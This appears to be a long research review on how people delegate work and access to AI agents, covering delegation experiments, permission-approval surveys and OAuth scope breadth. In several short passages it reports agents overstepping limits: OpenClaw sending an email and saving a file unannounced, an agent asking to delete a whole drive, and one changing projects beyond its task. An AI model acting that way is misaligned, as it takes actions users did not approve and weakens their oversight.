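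When players were asked which AI they would want in future, 44 percent chose the advisor and only 19 percent the delegate. Another 21 percent wanted no AI, and the rest chose the coach. But groups with the delegate created more total value than groups without AI in an earlier experiment, while groups with the advisor or the coach created about the same. Zhu and colleagues attribute the advisor and coach groups' lack of improvement to players who changed or ignored good recommendations.

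The evidence that players lost out by preferring control is weak. The delegate's benefit to groups is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, although the paper's abstract describes it as significant. The estimated gain for an individual player was smaller and also uncertain, partly because the other players shared the benefit of better offers. The researchers had also avoided telling players that the AI was better at the game. Under those conditions, preferring the advisor was sensible.

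People also used the delegate more than their answers suggest. About 65 percent let it make at least one proposal, compared with 72 percent for the advisor.

### What people say they would delegate

Surveys that describe a task and ask how much of it an AI should do also find that few people want to hand over everything. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) reports a survey in which online workers in the United States each considered one of 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. They chose between doing it without AI, leading with the AI's help, letting the AI lead with a person's help, and full automation. They most often wanted a human to lead with the AI's help, and none of the tasks had an average answer that rounded to full automation.

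The last result is weaker than it sounds. Each version of the survey had only about five answers per task, and with five answers the average could reach that level only if at least three people chose full automation. People also disagreed so much about individual tasks that the average answer reflects few people's views. Cleaning your house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the tasks they disagreed about most.

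That survey also predates ChatGPT. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents between April and July 2026. Each person considered nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

| Wanted the AI to do | All answers | Communication | Mental health and emotional support |
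|---|---|---|---|
| None of the task | 16.0% | – | 31.8% |
| A little | 17.7% | – | – |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% | – | – |
| A lot | 25.8% | – | – |
| The entire task | 15.0% | 25.3% | 10.0% |

About 41 percent of answers favoured giving the AI a lot or all of the task, so respondents were often willing to delegate. But everyone in the sample had used AI before, and 62 percent viewed it positively, so the public as a whole might want to delegate less.

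Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe how the AI should do the task, and concluded that many want to keep oversight or the final decision. People explicitly asked for this in only 8.8 percent of the written answers, while in 48 percent they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself. Some may have taken a final check for granted, but it would be risky for a designer to assume so.

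Neither survey can show that people delegate too little, because neither compares what people want with how well the AI would do. In the 2026 survey, people who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it. That worry may be a good reason to keep a task, even if the AI would do it better.

### Not knowing which tasks to hand over

Someone who is willing to delegate still has to choose what to delegate. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people do this, with 902 participants in two main studies. Participants had to identify what was in each of 100 photographs, with ten possible answers for each. The AI was an image classifier that got 77 of the 100 right.

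In the first study, some people labelled all the images themselves, while others could delegate any image to the AI. Those who could delegate knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answer, and they earned five cents for each correct label, whether it was theirs or the AI's. The researchers also tested the reverse arrangement, in which the AI delegated to people. For each image, the AI estimated the chance that its answer was right, and it passed the image to a person when that estimate was below 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone.

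| Who did the work | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, delegating to people | 87.0% |

People with the button for delegating images to the AI did 2.3 percentage points better than people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They would have done better by delegating every image. Joint work beat the AI alone only when the AI chose which images to delegate. In that case, almost every pair did better than the AI alone, and only three of 146 did worse.

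The AI's success depended on a good estimate of when it was likely to be wrong. Its scores implied that it would get about 77 images right, and it did. Fügener and colleagues use the term metaknowledge for a person's ability to tell which tasks they can do correctly, and they suspected that people had too little of it. People delegated more as the images got harder, but once fewer than 70 percent of people could label an image, further difficulty made no difference to how often they delegated it.

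### Why a good rule wasn't enough

The second study tested whether people had simply lacked a good rule for delegating. It asked 453 new participants to rate how sure they were of each answer, from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as before. The researchers advised another group to keep the images they rated 4 and delegate the rest. For a third group, the computer applied this rule automatically.

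Delegation rose from 13 percent of images in the first group to about 34 percent in the other two. Accuracy rose much less, from 74.8 percent to 76.7 percent with the advice and 77.5 percent with the automatic rule. Neither result was reliably different from the AI's 77 percent, so delegating selected images was about as accurate as delegating all of them.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a person would label 70 of 100 images correctly, and the AI would correctly label 77 percent of any images she gives it. She keeps the images she feels sure of and delegates the 30 she doubts. The AI gets about 23 of those right, but how many of the other 70 she gets right depends on which ones she doubted.

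| Of the 30 images she doubts | She gets right, of the 70 she keeps | Total right |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 are ones she would get wrong | 70 | 93 |
| 15 are ones she would get wrong | 55 | 78 |
| 9 are ones she would get wrong, as if picked at random | 49 | 72 |

If she delegated everything, the total would be 77. She follows the same rule perfectly in each row. When her doubts are no better than chance, she delegates many images she would have got right and keeps many she gets wrong, so she would do best to delegate everything. The example is generous about the gains from delegating hard images, because images that are hard for people are often hard for the AI too.

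In the real experiment, people's certainty gave some indication of whether they were right. Those who could delegate freely got 43 percent of the answers they kept right when they felt least sure and 87 percent when they felt most sure. On the harder images, though, average certainty did not predict how many people got an image right. In the version published in 2022, the researchers describe poor metaknowledge as an unconscious trait that limits how well people can work with AI.

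Fügener and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion wasn't the problem, because people delegated the images they felt unsure about and followed good advice when they got it. This explains why accuracy stayed low after people began delegating more, but it explains less well why they had delegated so little before. In the group without advice, half the participants delegated eight images or fewer, and a quarter delegated at most one, even though people working alone got about 28 wrong. The researchers also suspect that some people under the automatic rule exaggerated their certainty to keep their images. Some reluctance to delegate probably remained alongside the poor metaknowledge.

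A smaller follow-up provides some evidence against the idea that seeing an AI make mistakes puts people off delegating to it. Of 289 participants, about half saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every image. They delegated 12.4 percent of images, compared with 12.0 percent for those without feedback. But accuracy was only about 54 percent in both groups, so many participants may not have been trying hard.

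In the condition with the best result, participants labelled all 100 images, and the researchers later worked out which answers the AI would have replaced. That is a fair way to calculate accuracy, but no AI actually sent anybody an image, so the result can't show how people would behave if they received only the hard cases.

For software agents, the result favours letting the agent work alone and ask when it is unsure over having the user decide each time. This requires the agent to judge its own uncertainty accurately. Researchers can check a classifier's confidence that a photograph shows a poodle against thousands of labelled photographs, but it is much harder to check an agent's confidence that its user would want a particular email sent.

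### Making people less sure of themselves

Poor metaknowledge might be easier to improve than the word "trait" suggests. In *Knowing (Not) to Know* (2025), von Zahn and colleagues gave each of 149 German estate agents the details of four apartments and asked them to predict each listing price or delegate the prediction to an AI. A randomly chosen group saw how each feature, such as living space, generally affected the AI's predictions. The others saw no explanation. Nobody saw the AI's prediction for an apartment before deciding whether to delegate.

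The estate agents greatly overestimated their own accuracy. Those without an explanation expected 54 percent of their predictions to be within 10 percent of the real price, but only 11 percent were. The explanation lowered that expectation to 44 percent but did not significantly improve their own predictions. Estate agents who received it delegated 54 percent of the time instead of 41, and the average error of the final predictions fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. If they had delegated every prediction, it would have been about €114,000.

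In a second experiment, 200 people who worked in finance or insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. The explanation raised delegation from 53.5 to 59.1 percent and accuracy from 63.2 to 66.0 percent. This time the researchers also measured confidence for each loan and compared it with how accurately an earlier group had predicted the same loans.

| | Harder loans | Easier loans |
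|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 46.2% | 80.5% |
| Confidence without the explanation | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Confidence with the explanation | 61.0% | 66.2% |

Without the explanation, these professionals were almost as confident about loans they were likely to get wrong as about loans they were likely to get right. The explanation widened the gap in confidence from about 2 points to 5, while the gap in accuracy was 34 points. It helped them distinguish between the two groups a little, but mostly made them less confident about all the loans, including the easier ones, where they were already underconfident.

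Lower confidence helped in the first experiment because the AI was better than the estate agents. Von Zahn and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation based on misleading patterns could make people doubt themselves when they shouldn't. A designer who wants to improve delegation therefore has to know that the AI performs better than the people using it. The effect on self-confidence appeared only when the AI's reasoning differed from the person's own.

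### When people hand over readily

Other experiments have found that people prefer advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people making several kinds of predictions gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Most academics they surveyed had not expected this. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The finding is compatible with algorithm aversion, because Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also found that people trusted a model they had not yet seen make mistakes. Taking advice also gives up less authority than delegating, since the person still decides.

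People also delegate readily to an AI that shares their work. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent that could write and edit text, choose images and send messages. People delegated 17 percent more work to an AI partner than to a human one and made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text. Teams with an AI produced 50 percent more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images.

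People probably delegated more to the AI partly because they didn't have to worry about overloading it or owing it a favour. The experiment compares delegation to an AI with delegation to a person, so it doesn't show whether people delegated the right amount. More delegation was associated with better text but not better images, and the advertisements became more alike. The agent could do everything in the shared workspace except submit an advertisement, which a human had to do.

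Some people may delegate readily because they expect an AI to choose as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had people make economic choices, such as ones about risk, and predict what an AI would choose for a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose themselves than to what the AI chose. A person who makes this mistake will see less need to state her preferences or check the result, and will tend to give the AI too much authority.

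People can also delegate to avoid blame rather than to get a task done well. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher found that when people let someone else make an unfair choice, the punishment fell mostly on the person who made it. The delegates were human, but a manager could try to shift blame to software in the same way.

Köbis and colleagues (2025) found something similar with honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75 percent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine that reported for them, and between 12 and 16 percent when they only had to set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

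A person can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out a lie, which she would have to do if she wrote a rule to report every die roll as a six. So a user may give an agent a broad goal and plenty of freedom mainly because she would rather not specify how it gets there, not because she trusts its judgement more.

### Handing over a judgement and handing over access

Most of these experiments concern who should make a judgement, such as a forecast or a label. They provide strong evidence that people delegate such judgements badly, often by keeping too many for themselves. But a wrong forecast in a laboratory costs the participant the same few cents or small bonus whether she or the algorithm made it, so the better choice is whichever of them is right more often.

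Access to an email account is different, because an assistant that mishandles fewer replies than the employee does could still make more serious mistakes. To reply, the assistant may also need permission to read the whole mailbox, which creates a risk even on days when the employee doesn't use the assistant. The experiments didn't vary what the algorithm could read, how long its access lasted, or whether anyone could undo its actions.

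One person can therefore make both errors with the same assistant. After one bad draft, the employee might go back to writing every reply herself, as research on algorithm aversion would predict, but forget to disconnect the assistant from her mailbox. She would then still bear the risk of giving it access while getting no work from it. Researchers could measure how common this is by checking how often people who stop using an agent also revoke its permissions.

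## The view that people fit authority to the task

On this view, people give an agent less authority over a task the more harm a mistake would do. Someone who gives an agent a lot of freedom with one task and almost none with another may therefore be judging both correctly. A student might let an agent search her files all day but still want to read every email before the agent sends it. Researchers who hold this view tend to criticize agents that offer one setting for everything, because users can't apply the distinctions they already make.

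People can treat tasks differently without judging them well. For this view to hold, they must base an agent's authority on the harm a task could cause rather than on how boring they find it, and they must apply that judgment when a permission prompt appears. Most of the evidence for the view concerns what people say they want.

### Five tasks with OpenClaw

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All of the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything similar. The researchers supplied invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures, including these three:

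| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted to approve the email significantly more than any other task. Pochampally and colleagues had expected the submission check to carry the highest stakes, since a mistake could cost a student her grade, but its ratings were similar to those of the low-stakes tasks. They conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want to approve an action. That desire seems to depend on whether the action is irreversible and visible to other people.

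Fitting authority to the task would be sensible, but the evidence that people do this is weaker than it looks, because the experiment compares an agent that acted with one that gave advice. In the submission check, OpenClaw only told the student which file to hand in, and she could look at the file before submitting it herself. The schedule task helps a little, because OpenClaw did act there, saving a file to the student's folder without mentioning it. Eight of the 20 students expressed surprise, but the group's wish for approval stayed low, as one would expect for a private change that is easy to undo.

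OpenClaw had also just sent the email without showing it to anyone, which all 20 students complained about, so the ratings partly reflect their surprise. The email also had the lowest success rating, which may explain some of the drop in trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility.

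The students had asked OpenClaw to send the email. One said it should have stopped first anyway, because there might have been something to add or take out. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that a user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked first. Evidently, people who tell an agent to send an email may still want to see it before it goes. But one extra prompt is little trouble in a 45-minute session, and the students might have wanted fewer prompts after a week of them.

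### Changing one feature at a time

To test whether reversibility matters by itself, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) did this for online shopping. Fifteen people read cards describing a shopper and a product, put themselves in the shopper's place, and chose whether an agent should leave the product alone, ask first or buy it automatically. The researchers started from a case in which everything favoured buying and changed one feature, such as whether the shopper could return the product.

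Each main feature (product information, return policy, price and urgency) shifted people's answers. People agreed most about reversibility, but their overall agreement was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even in the most favourable cases, people withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers.

People's answers were too predictable for carelessness to fully explain the low agreement. A statistical model trained on some of a person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median accuracy of about 72 percent. When the same model was trained on other people's answers, its accuracy was between 30 and 68 percent. So people seem to have their own rules, although Shimizu and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same question twice to check whether those rules were stable.

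The rules may not closely match the size of the possible loss. People allowed automatic purchase in 50 percent of answers about hotels and 25 percent of answers about clothing, shoes and jewellery, although a hotel booking often costs more than a pair of shoes. They were also playing a role and spent no real money. Two of the fifteen participants co-wrote the paper, but excluding them didn't change the main results.

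Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share in different situations. Their choices depended on the situation but were consistent within each one, and the researchers' model could predict them with 85 percent accuracy. But participants often granted more or less access than was appropriate.

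### What software practitioners say they would allow

People who use agents at work describe distinctions like these in more detail. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The interviewees said they considered how far an action reached, what could go wrong, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The survey answers followed the same lines:

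| Request or circumstance | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to allow | 98.1% |
| A controlled or isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited access | More likely to allow | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to allow | 69.2% |
| An action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never allow | 61.7% |
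| Access to email or other personal information | Would never allow | 58.9% |
| Full administrator control of the computer | Would never allow | 56.1% |

These answers closely match the tests of a good grant. Respondents favoured actions that do little damage, and access limited to what the task requires. Several interviewees also thought about how to recover if something went wrong. One, whose agent had once asked to delete the computer's entire C drive, prefers to delete files by hand and keeps backups.

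However, Salerno and colleagues took the survey's options from the interviews, so respondents only had to recognize a sensible answer. Respondents' saying that they are more likely to allow read-only access also doesn't show how often they refuse other kinds of access. And people can still grant broad access for a narrow task. One interviewee asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and the agent changed other projects.

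### Reasons other than harm

Developers also keep control for reasons that have little to do with risk. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers to describe in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle. Three AI models used fixed rules to sort the 1,535 answers into five levels of autonomy, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with how the models had sorted it.

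In the median answer, the developer let AI do the work but required their own approval before the work took effect. Developers accepted that much autonomy or less in 74 percent of answers. In the other 26 percent, they let AI act without requiring their approval, including 16 percent in which they accepted full automation.

The level of autonomy people accepted clearly varied with the type of task. Compared with coding and similar work, the odds of accepting a higher level were 58 percent lower for design and planning, and 67 percent lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring, communication and learning. The odds were 67 percent higher for testing, code review and security.

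Some developers explained these differences in terms of harm, and one said that a mistake in planning can derail an entire project. But those who objected to AI mentoring mostly said that relationships between people matter, a reason unrelated to the software's reliability. The more a developer identified with a task, the less autonomy they accepted. The task's perceived importance made no significant difference. Feeling accountable for a task made developers less willing to let AI produce the work instead of only making suggestions, but it didn't significantly affect the overall level of autonomy they accepted.

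More worryingly, developers were more willing to give up required approval on tasks they found more mentally demanding, much like the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. If mistakes are also hardest to spot on these tasks, developers are giving up the final say where a check would be most useful.

Choudhuri and colleagues studied one company with a strong interest in AI, and asked developers about their hopes for the next few years rather than their current settings. They found that developers distinguish between tasks, but only partly according to what could go wrong.

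### Who deletes the record

In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues recorded what people did instead of asking what they would do. They built a website for managing posts and user accounts, and gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks that involved viewing, creating, updating or deleting records. Fifty of the students could either do each task themselves or ask a chat assistant to do it. The researchers told half of these 50 to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

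Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task for both deleting and viewing, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating. The differences weren't statistically significant. If students had kept the risky work for themselves, they should have used the assistant least for deleting. Differences between individual students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant.

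This is weak evidence against the view. Deleting a record on a website built for an experiment does the student no harm, so there was little risk to respond to. Message counts also don't measure how carefully someone worded a request or checked the result, and the site made checking easy by opening the relevant page after the assistant had finished. A person can reasonably hand over a deletion and then make sure that the right record has gone. Dizon and colleagues themselves call the result on risk inconclusive.

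### Differences between developers

A survey of developers who already use coding agents poses a larger challenge to this view. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers to rate how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Ratings of 4 or 5 were more common for testing (53 percent of developers) and documentation (51 percent) than for security and compliance (39 percent) and planning (34 percent). That order seems sensible, but the ratings for each activity covered the whole scale. For example, 12 percent of developers supervised testing closely, and 13 percent let agents plan independently.

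To compare the two kinds of difference, the researchers used a model that splits each rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.1 percent for differences between activities. Variance is a squared quantity, so a typical difference between developers was about 3.6 times as large as a typical difference between activities. Knowing who developed an agent is therefore much more useful for predicting how much freedom it has than knowing what kind of work it does.

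The Microsoft survey supports the same conclusion. The task and developer characteristics that Choudhuri and colleagues measured together explained only 7 percent of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Accounting for other stable differences between developers raised this to 49 percent.

It would be easy to conclude that people hardly distinguish between tasks at all. But that doesn't follow, because the remaining 70.3 percent of the variance in the survey of 203 developers can include a great deal of judgement about tasks. Here is an extreme example with invented ratings:

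| | Testing | Documentation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Average** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ana and Ben have the same average, and so do the two activities. In the model, neither developers nor activities would therefore explain any of the variation, and all of it would fall into the remainder. Yet Ana and Ben each distinguish sharply between the two activities. Ana might have excellent backups and no time to correct bad documentation, while Ben might work on a system where a careless test could damage live data.

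The remainder also contains hasty answers and misunderstood questions. Each developer rated each activity only once, so the researchers can't tell how much of it is judgement rather than noise. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help separate the two. The shopping study suggests that at least some of it is judgement, since its participants disagreed with one another but each followed their own pattern.

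Type of activity is also a crude measure of risk. "Testing" could mean checking a calculation on a laptop or running a script against a customer database. Developers may therefore still consider harm, even though the 2.1 percent figure shows that they don't share a strong common ranking of activities. The lack of a common ranking is a problem for any company that wants to set one default for everyone.

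### Approving without close review

Other results from the same survey are harder to reconcile with the view. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64 percent said they often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet and connected tools. Developers therefore review some sensitive actions more closely, but the difference is modest.

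Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant. A developer can reread finished code at any time, but she has to judge an action before it happens, often in the middle of something else, and its effects may never appear in the code.

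Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review agents' actions more closely either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such awareness. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

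These are associations in a survey taken at one time, and hearing about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users of agents probably hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey, people who knew of incidents still had 2.8 times the odds of often approving actions without close review. But heavy users may differ in other ways, such as how busy they are. Some people may have learned about the dangers from their own careless approvals. People who are frank about incidents may also be franker about their habits.

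Developers of safety-critical systems may have separate test machines and colleagues who check everything before release, so a quick approval might do less harm there than the term "safety-critical" suggests. The survey has no data on what happened after the approvals, so it can't show whether this is true.

Even so, the pattern is the reverse of what we would expect if developers matched their attention to the risk, since those whose mistakes could injure someone should then be among the most careful. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also didn't make up for it with other precautions. In 48 of 77 comparisons between activities and types of action, higher autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review, and it was never significantly related to the use of safeguards.

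### What people want confirmed and what they read

People who want an agent to ask before acting don't always review its requests closely. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 63 percent of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64 percent said they often approved some type of action without close review, so at least 27 percent of the sample did both. These developers have kept the right to decide but often don't use it, although some may be saving their attention for the riskiest requests.

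Salerno and colleagues found a similar mismatch within their survey. When asked about attention in general, 70 percent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but when asked how they handled requests, only 48 percent said they read them carefully. A third said they skimmed, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee described giving up on reading requests three hours before a deadline.

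Skimming could still be part of a good strategy. In the same survey, 77 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. Someone who skims routine requests and stops at dangerous ones fits her attention to the risk and saves a lot of time. But this only works if she notices the dangerous ones while skimming, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they saw.

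People may judge an agent's actions better when they have something concrete to examine. Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of what an agent has changed, less often approved four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. The diff may help them judge the action, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest, or careful developers may simply be more likely to inspect diffs and review actions closely.

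Many prompts, like the one to run setup.py, give users little to examine. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an agent that proposes the same command to clear out old files and rebuild a program in two projects. The two prompts look identical, but the command runs instructions stored in each project, so it can be harmless in one and destructive in the other.

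## The view that access scopes and default settings make the choice

On the fourth view, users usually can't fit an agent's authority to the task because the software doesn't offer a permission that matches it. The companies that hold the data define the access scopes, developers choose which ones to request, and the agent's maker decides whether the agent asks before acting. By the time the user sees a permission screen, she may only be able to decide whether to use the product. Researchers who take this view care less about how closely people read these screens, because careful and careless readers often grant the same access.

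This view needs evidence that people would have chosen differently if they could. If users would have granted access to their whole mailbox even if offered a narrower option, the broad scope didn't change their decision.

### One flight, all the email

Uber has a feature that looks for flight confirmations in a customer's email so that it can suggest a ride when she lands. The feature needs only the dates and times of her flights. But it has to request permission to read all her email because, according to Li and colleagues' OAuthHub study, no narrower Gmail scope would work.

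The eight Gmail scopes in Google's *Restricted Scopes* separate reading mail from composing it or changing settings, for example, but none can allow access to an airline's messages without also allowing access to a doctor's. Google also has narrower scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail. One lets an add-on view messages when the customer interacts with it, but she would have to open the add-on for every booking, and the feature is meant to find flights by itself.

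Even a customer who fully understands the request must either share every message or do without the feature. One participant in Li and colleagues' research wanted to let Uber see only a separate folder of travel emails.

Providers sometimes write narrower scopes. Google Calendar used to offer apps either full event details or nothing, and later added a scope that shows only when someone is free or busy. But apps' needs vary a lot. One app collects receipts from email for expense claims, and another collects hotel bookings. Google would have to maintain a separate scope for each purpose, developers would have to learn them all, and older apps would have to keep working in the meantime.

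### How much more apps request than they need

Li and colleagues installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace for work software and recorded what access each one requested. Two of the researchers then independently judged what access each app needed, based on its description. By their judgment, 50 of the apps, or 81 percent, requested more than they needed.

The researchers couldn't see the apps' code, so they may have missed functions that the descriptions leave out. They chose the apps for variety and stopped looking when the last ten had added no new type of data, so 81 percent isn't an estimate for all apps. The platform can't be blamed for all 50, because some developers may have requested a broad scope when a narrower one would have been enough.

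Access can also last longer than an app needs it. Seven of the 62 apps needed data only once, during set-up, and 36 needed it only when the user did something in the app. The other 19 needed it on a schedule. An ordinary OAuth grant lets all of them collect data at any time.

OAuthHub, the system that Li and colleagues built, gives some idea of how much of this data is surplus. It runs on the user's phone or computer, where it downloads her email, picks out the flight confirmations, extracts the dates and sends only those to Uber. In a trial, 18 students wrote similar filters for other apps. On the researchers' own data, these filters removed an average of 96 percent of the emails and 97 percent of the calendar events. The test data contained only 500 emails and 97 events, but the surplus is so large that a different mailbox would probably not change the conclusion.

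### When the request is narrower

Li and colleagues also tested whether people would respond differently to narrower requests. They showed 100 people in the United States three apps. For each app, a participant saw a randomly chosen request, either the usual one or a narrower one made possible by OAuthHub. Participants answered a question about what the app could access, and then said how likely they were to grant the request.

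| App | What the usual request covers | Understood the usual request | Understood the narrower request | Fall in denials with the narrower request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Viewing, editing, sharing and deleting all calendars | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| Uber | Reading all email | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| Notability, a note-taking app | Reading, writing and deleting files anywhere in Google Drive | 91% | 96% | 78% |

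A denial here means someone said they were somewhat or very unlikely to grant the request. For Zoom, denials fell from 42.5 percent to 12 percent.

More than 90 percent of the people Li and colleagues asked understood that the usual request gave full access, yet more than half were willing to grant it or undecided. This counts against the idea that people make broad grants only because they misunderstand them. The Android owners whom Felt and colleagues studied understood much less, but Li and colleagues asked about one request while people were looking at it. Misunderstanding could still explain many of the grants people make in a hurry.

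The drops in denials are less certain than the figures for understanding. Nobody connected a real account, and the question about access made people think about the scope just before they answered. In daily life, many would click through either screen without reading it. The researchers were also testing their own system. Still, participants' written explanations fit the numbers, since many who objected to the usual requests said the app would get more data than it needed.

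One broad scope can therefore cause both too much delegation and too little. Some people let Zoom delete calendar entries that have nothing to do with Zoom, while others turn down a connection they would have found useful. In the survey, about 30 of every 100 people refused the broad request but would have accepted the narrower one. An observer who saw only the refusals might have attributed them to distrust of software, but these people were objecting to how much access the request included.

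### What people had connected to their Google accounts

In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied access people had actually granted. They first asked 432 Google users what they remembered connecting to their accounts. For a second survey, 214 of these users installed a browser extension that read the list of connected apps from their account, then answered questions about particular apps.

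Of the 214 people, 143 (67 percent) had connected at least one app from another company, not counting services that used Google only for signing in. At least half of the 143 had three or more apps, and one person had 49. Many had forgotten about them. Among the returning participants who had said in the first survey that they hadn't granted an app access, or weren't sure, 55 percent had in fact done so. About four in five people with connected apps said they rarely or never reviewed them.

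The apps had held their access for 285 days on average, and one for almost seven years. Some participants had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised to find it still on the list. Google's servers still accept the token that the app's maker holds after a user deletes the app, and nothing on the phone would have shown these participants that the access continued.

Once they saw the list, 43 percent of people with apps wanted to remove at least one. Balash and colleagues found that the odds of wanting to remove an app were about a sixth as high if the person had used it in the past month. Finding the app's access beneficial had an effect of about the same size. Concern about the access made no significant difference, and neither did the number of permissions the app held, although that number is a crude measure of risk because one permission can cover a whole mailbox.

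It makes sense to remove an app that is no longer useful, because any risk it carries brings no benefit. But people who keep every app they use, whatever it can access, are considering how useful each app is but not how risky it is.

The same analysis contains some of the best evidence for the fourth view. People who wanted to change which data an app could reach had 5.8 times the odds of wanting to remove it. At the time, Google's page let users remove an app but not take away just one of its permissions. In their written answers, 27 participants said they wanted to do the latter with apps they had actually authorized. One wanted to keep Dropbox but end its access to contacts.

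### Concern about the wrong data, and trust in Google

Participants worried more about basic personal information than about email, calendars or cloud files. When an app could see their "personal info", 39 percent were at least moderately concerned, compared with fewer than 30 percent for each of the other five most common permissions. This looks backwards, because an app that can delete all of someone's email could do far more harm than one that knows their name and birthday.

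There are reasonable explanations. Sixty-one percent of participants thought the app had little or no need for the personal information, whereas they could see why an email app needed to read and send email. They seem to have judged access by whether the app needed it, the test of least privilege, more than by the harm it could do. Some also complained that they couldn't tell what "personal info" included. And participants rated only the apps they had connected. Someone who would hate to let an app read her email has probably never connected one, so her concern doesn't appear in the data.

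Balash and colleagues suggest that people may also extend their trust in Google to the apps that connect to it. The request appears on Google's own page, and some participants assumed that Google had approved the app or partnered with its maker. One said it was okay "since Google was allowing it", although Google tells users on that page to make sure they trust the app themselves. If this explanation is right, a platform's reputation influences the decision, as well as the options it offers. But the idea came up in only seven answers to one question and four to another, so it may not explain much of the lack of concern.

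The survey's participants were younger than the general population, and the permission they had granted most often was to record their activity in Google's games. Most of the apps they had connected were much less powerful than an assistant that can send email. People might review a more powerful connection more often, although nothing in the survey suggests that they would.

### Google's checkboxes

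Dawes (2018) announced in *More granular Google Account permissions with Google OAuth and APIs* that over the following months Google would start showing each permission in its own dialog, so that people could grant or deny them one at a time. Three years later, Balash and colleagues found that Dropbox, Zoom and the most popular apps in Google's marketplace still used all-or-nothing requests.

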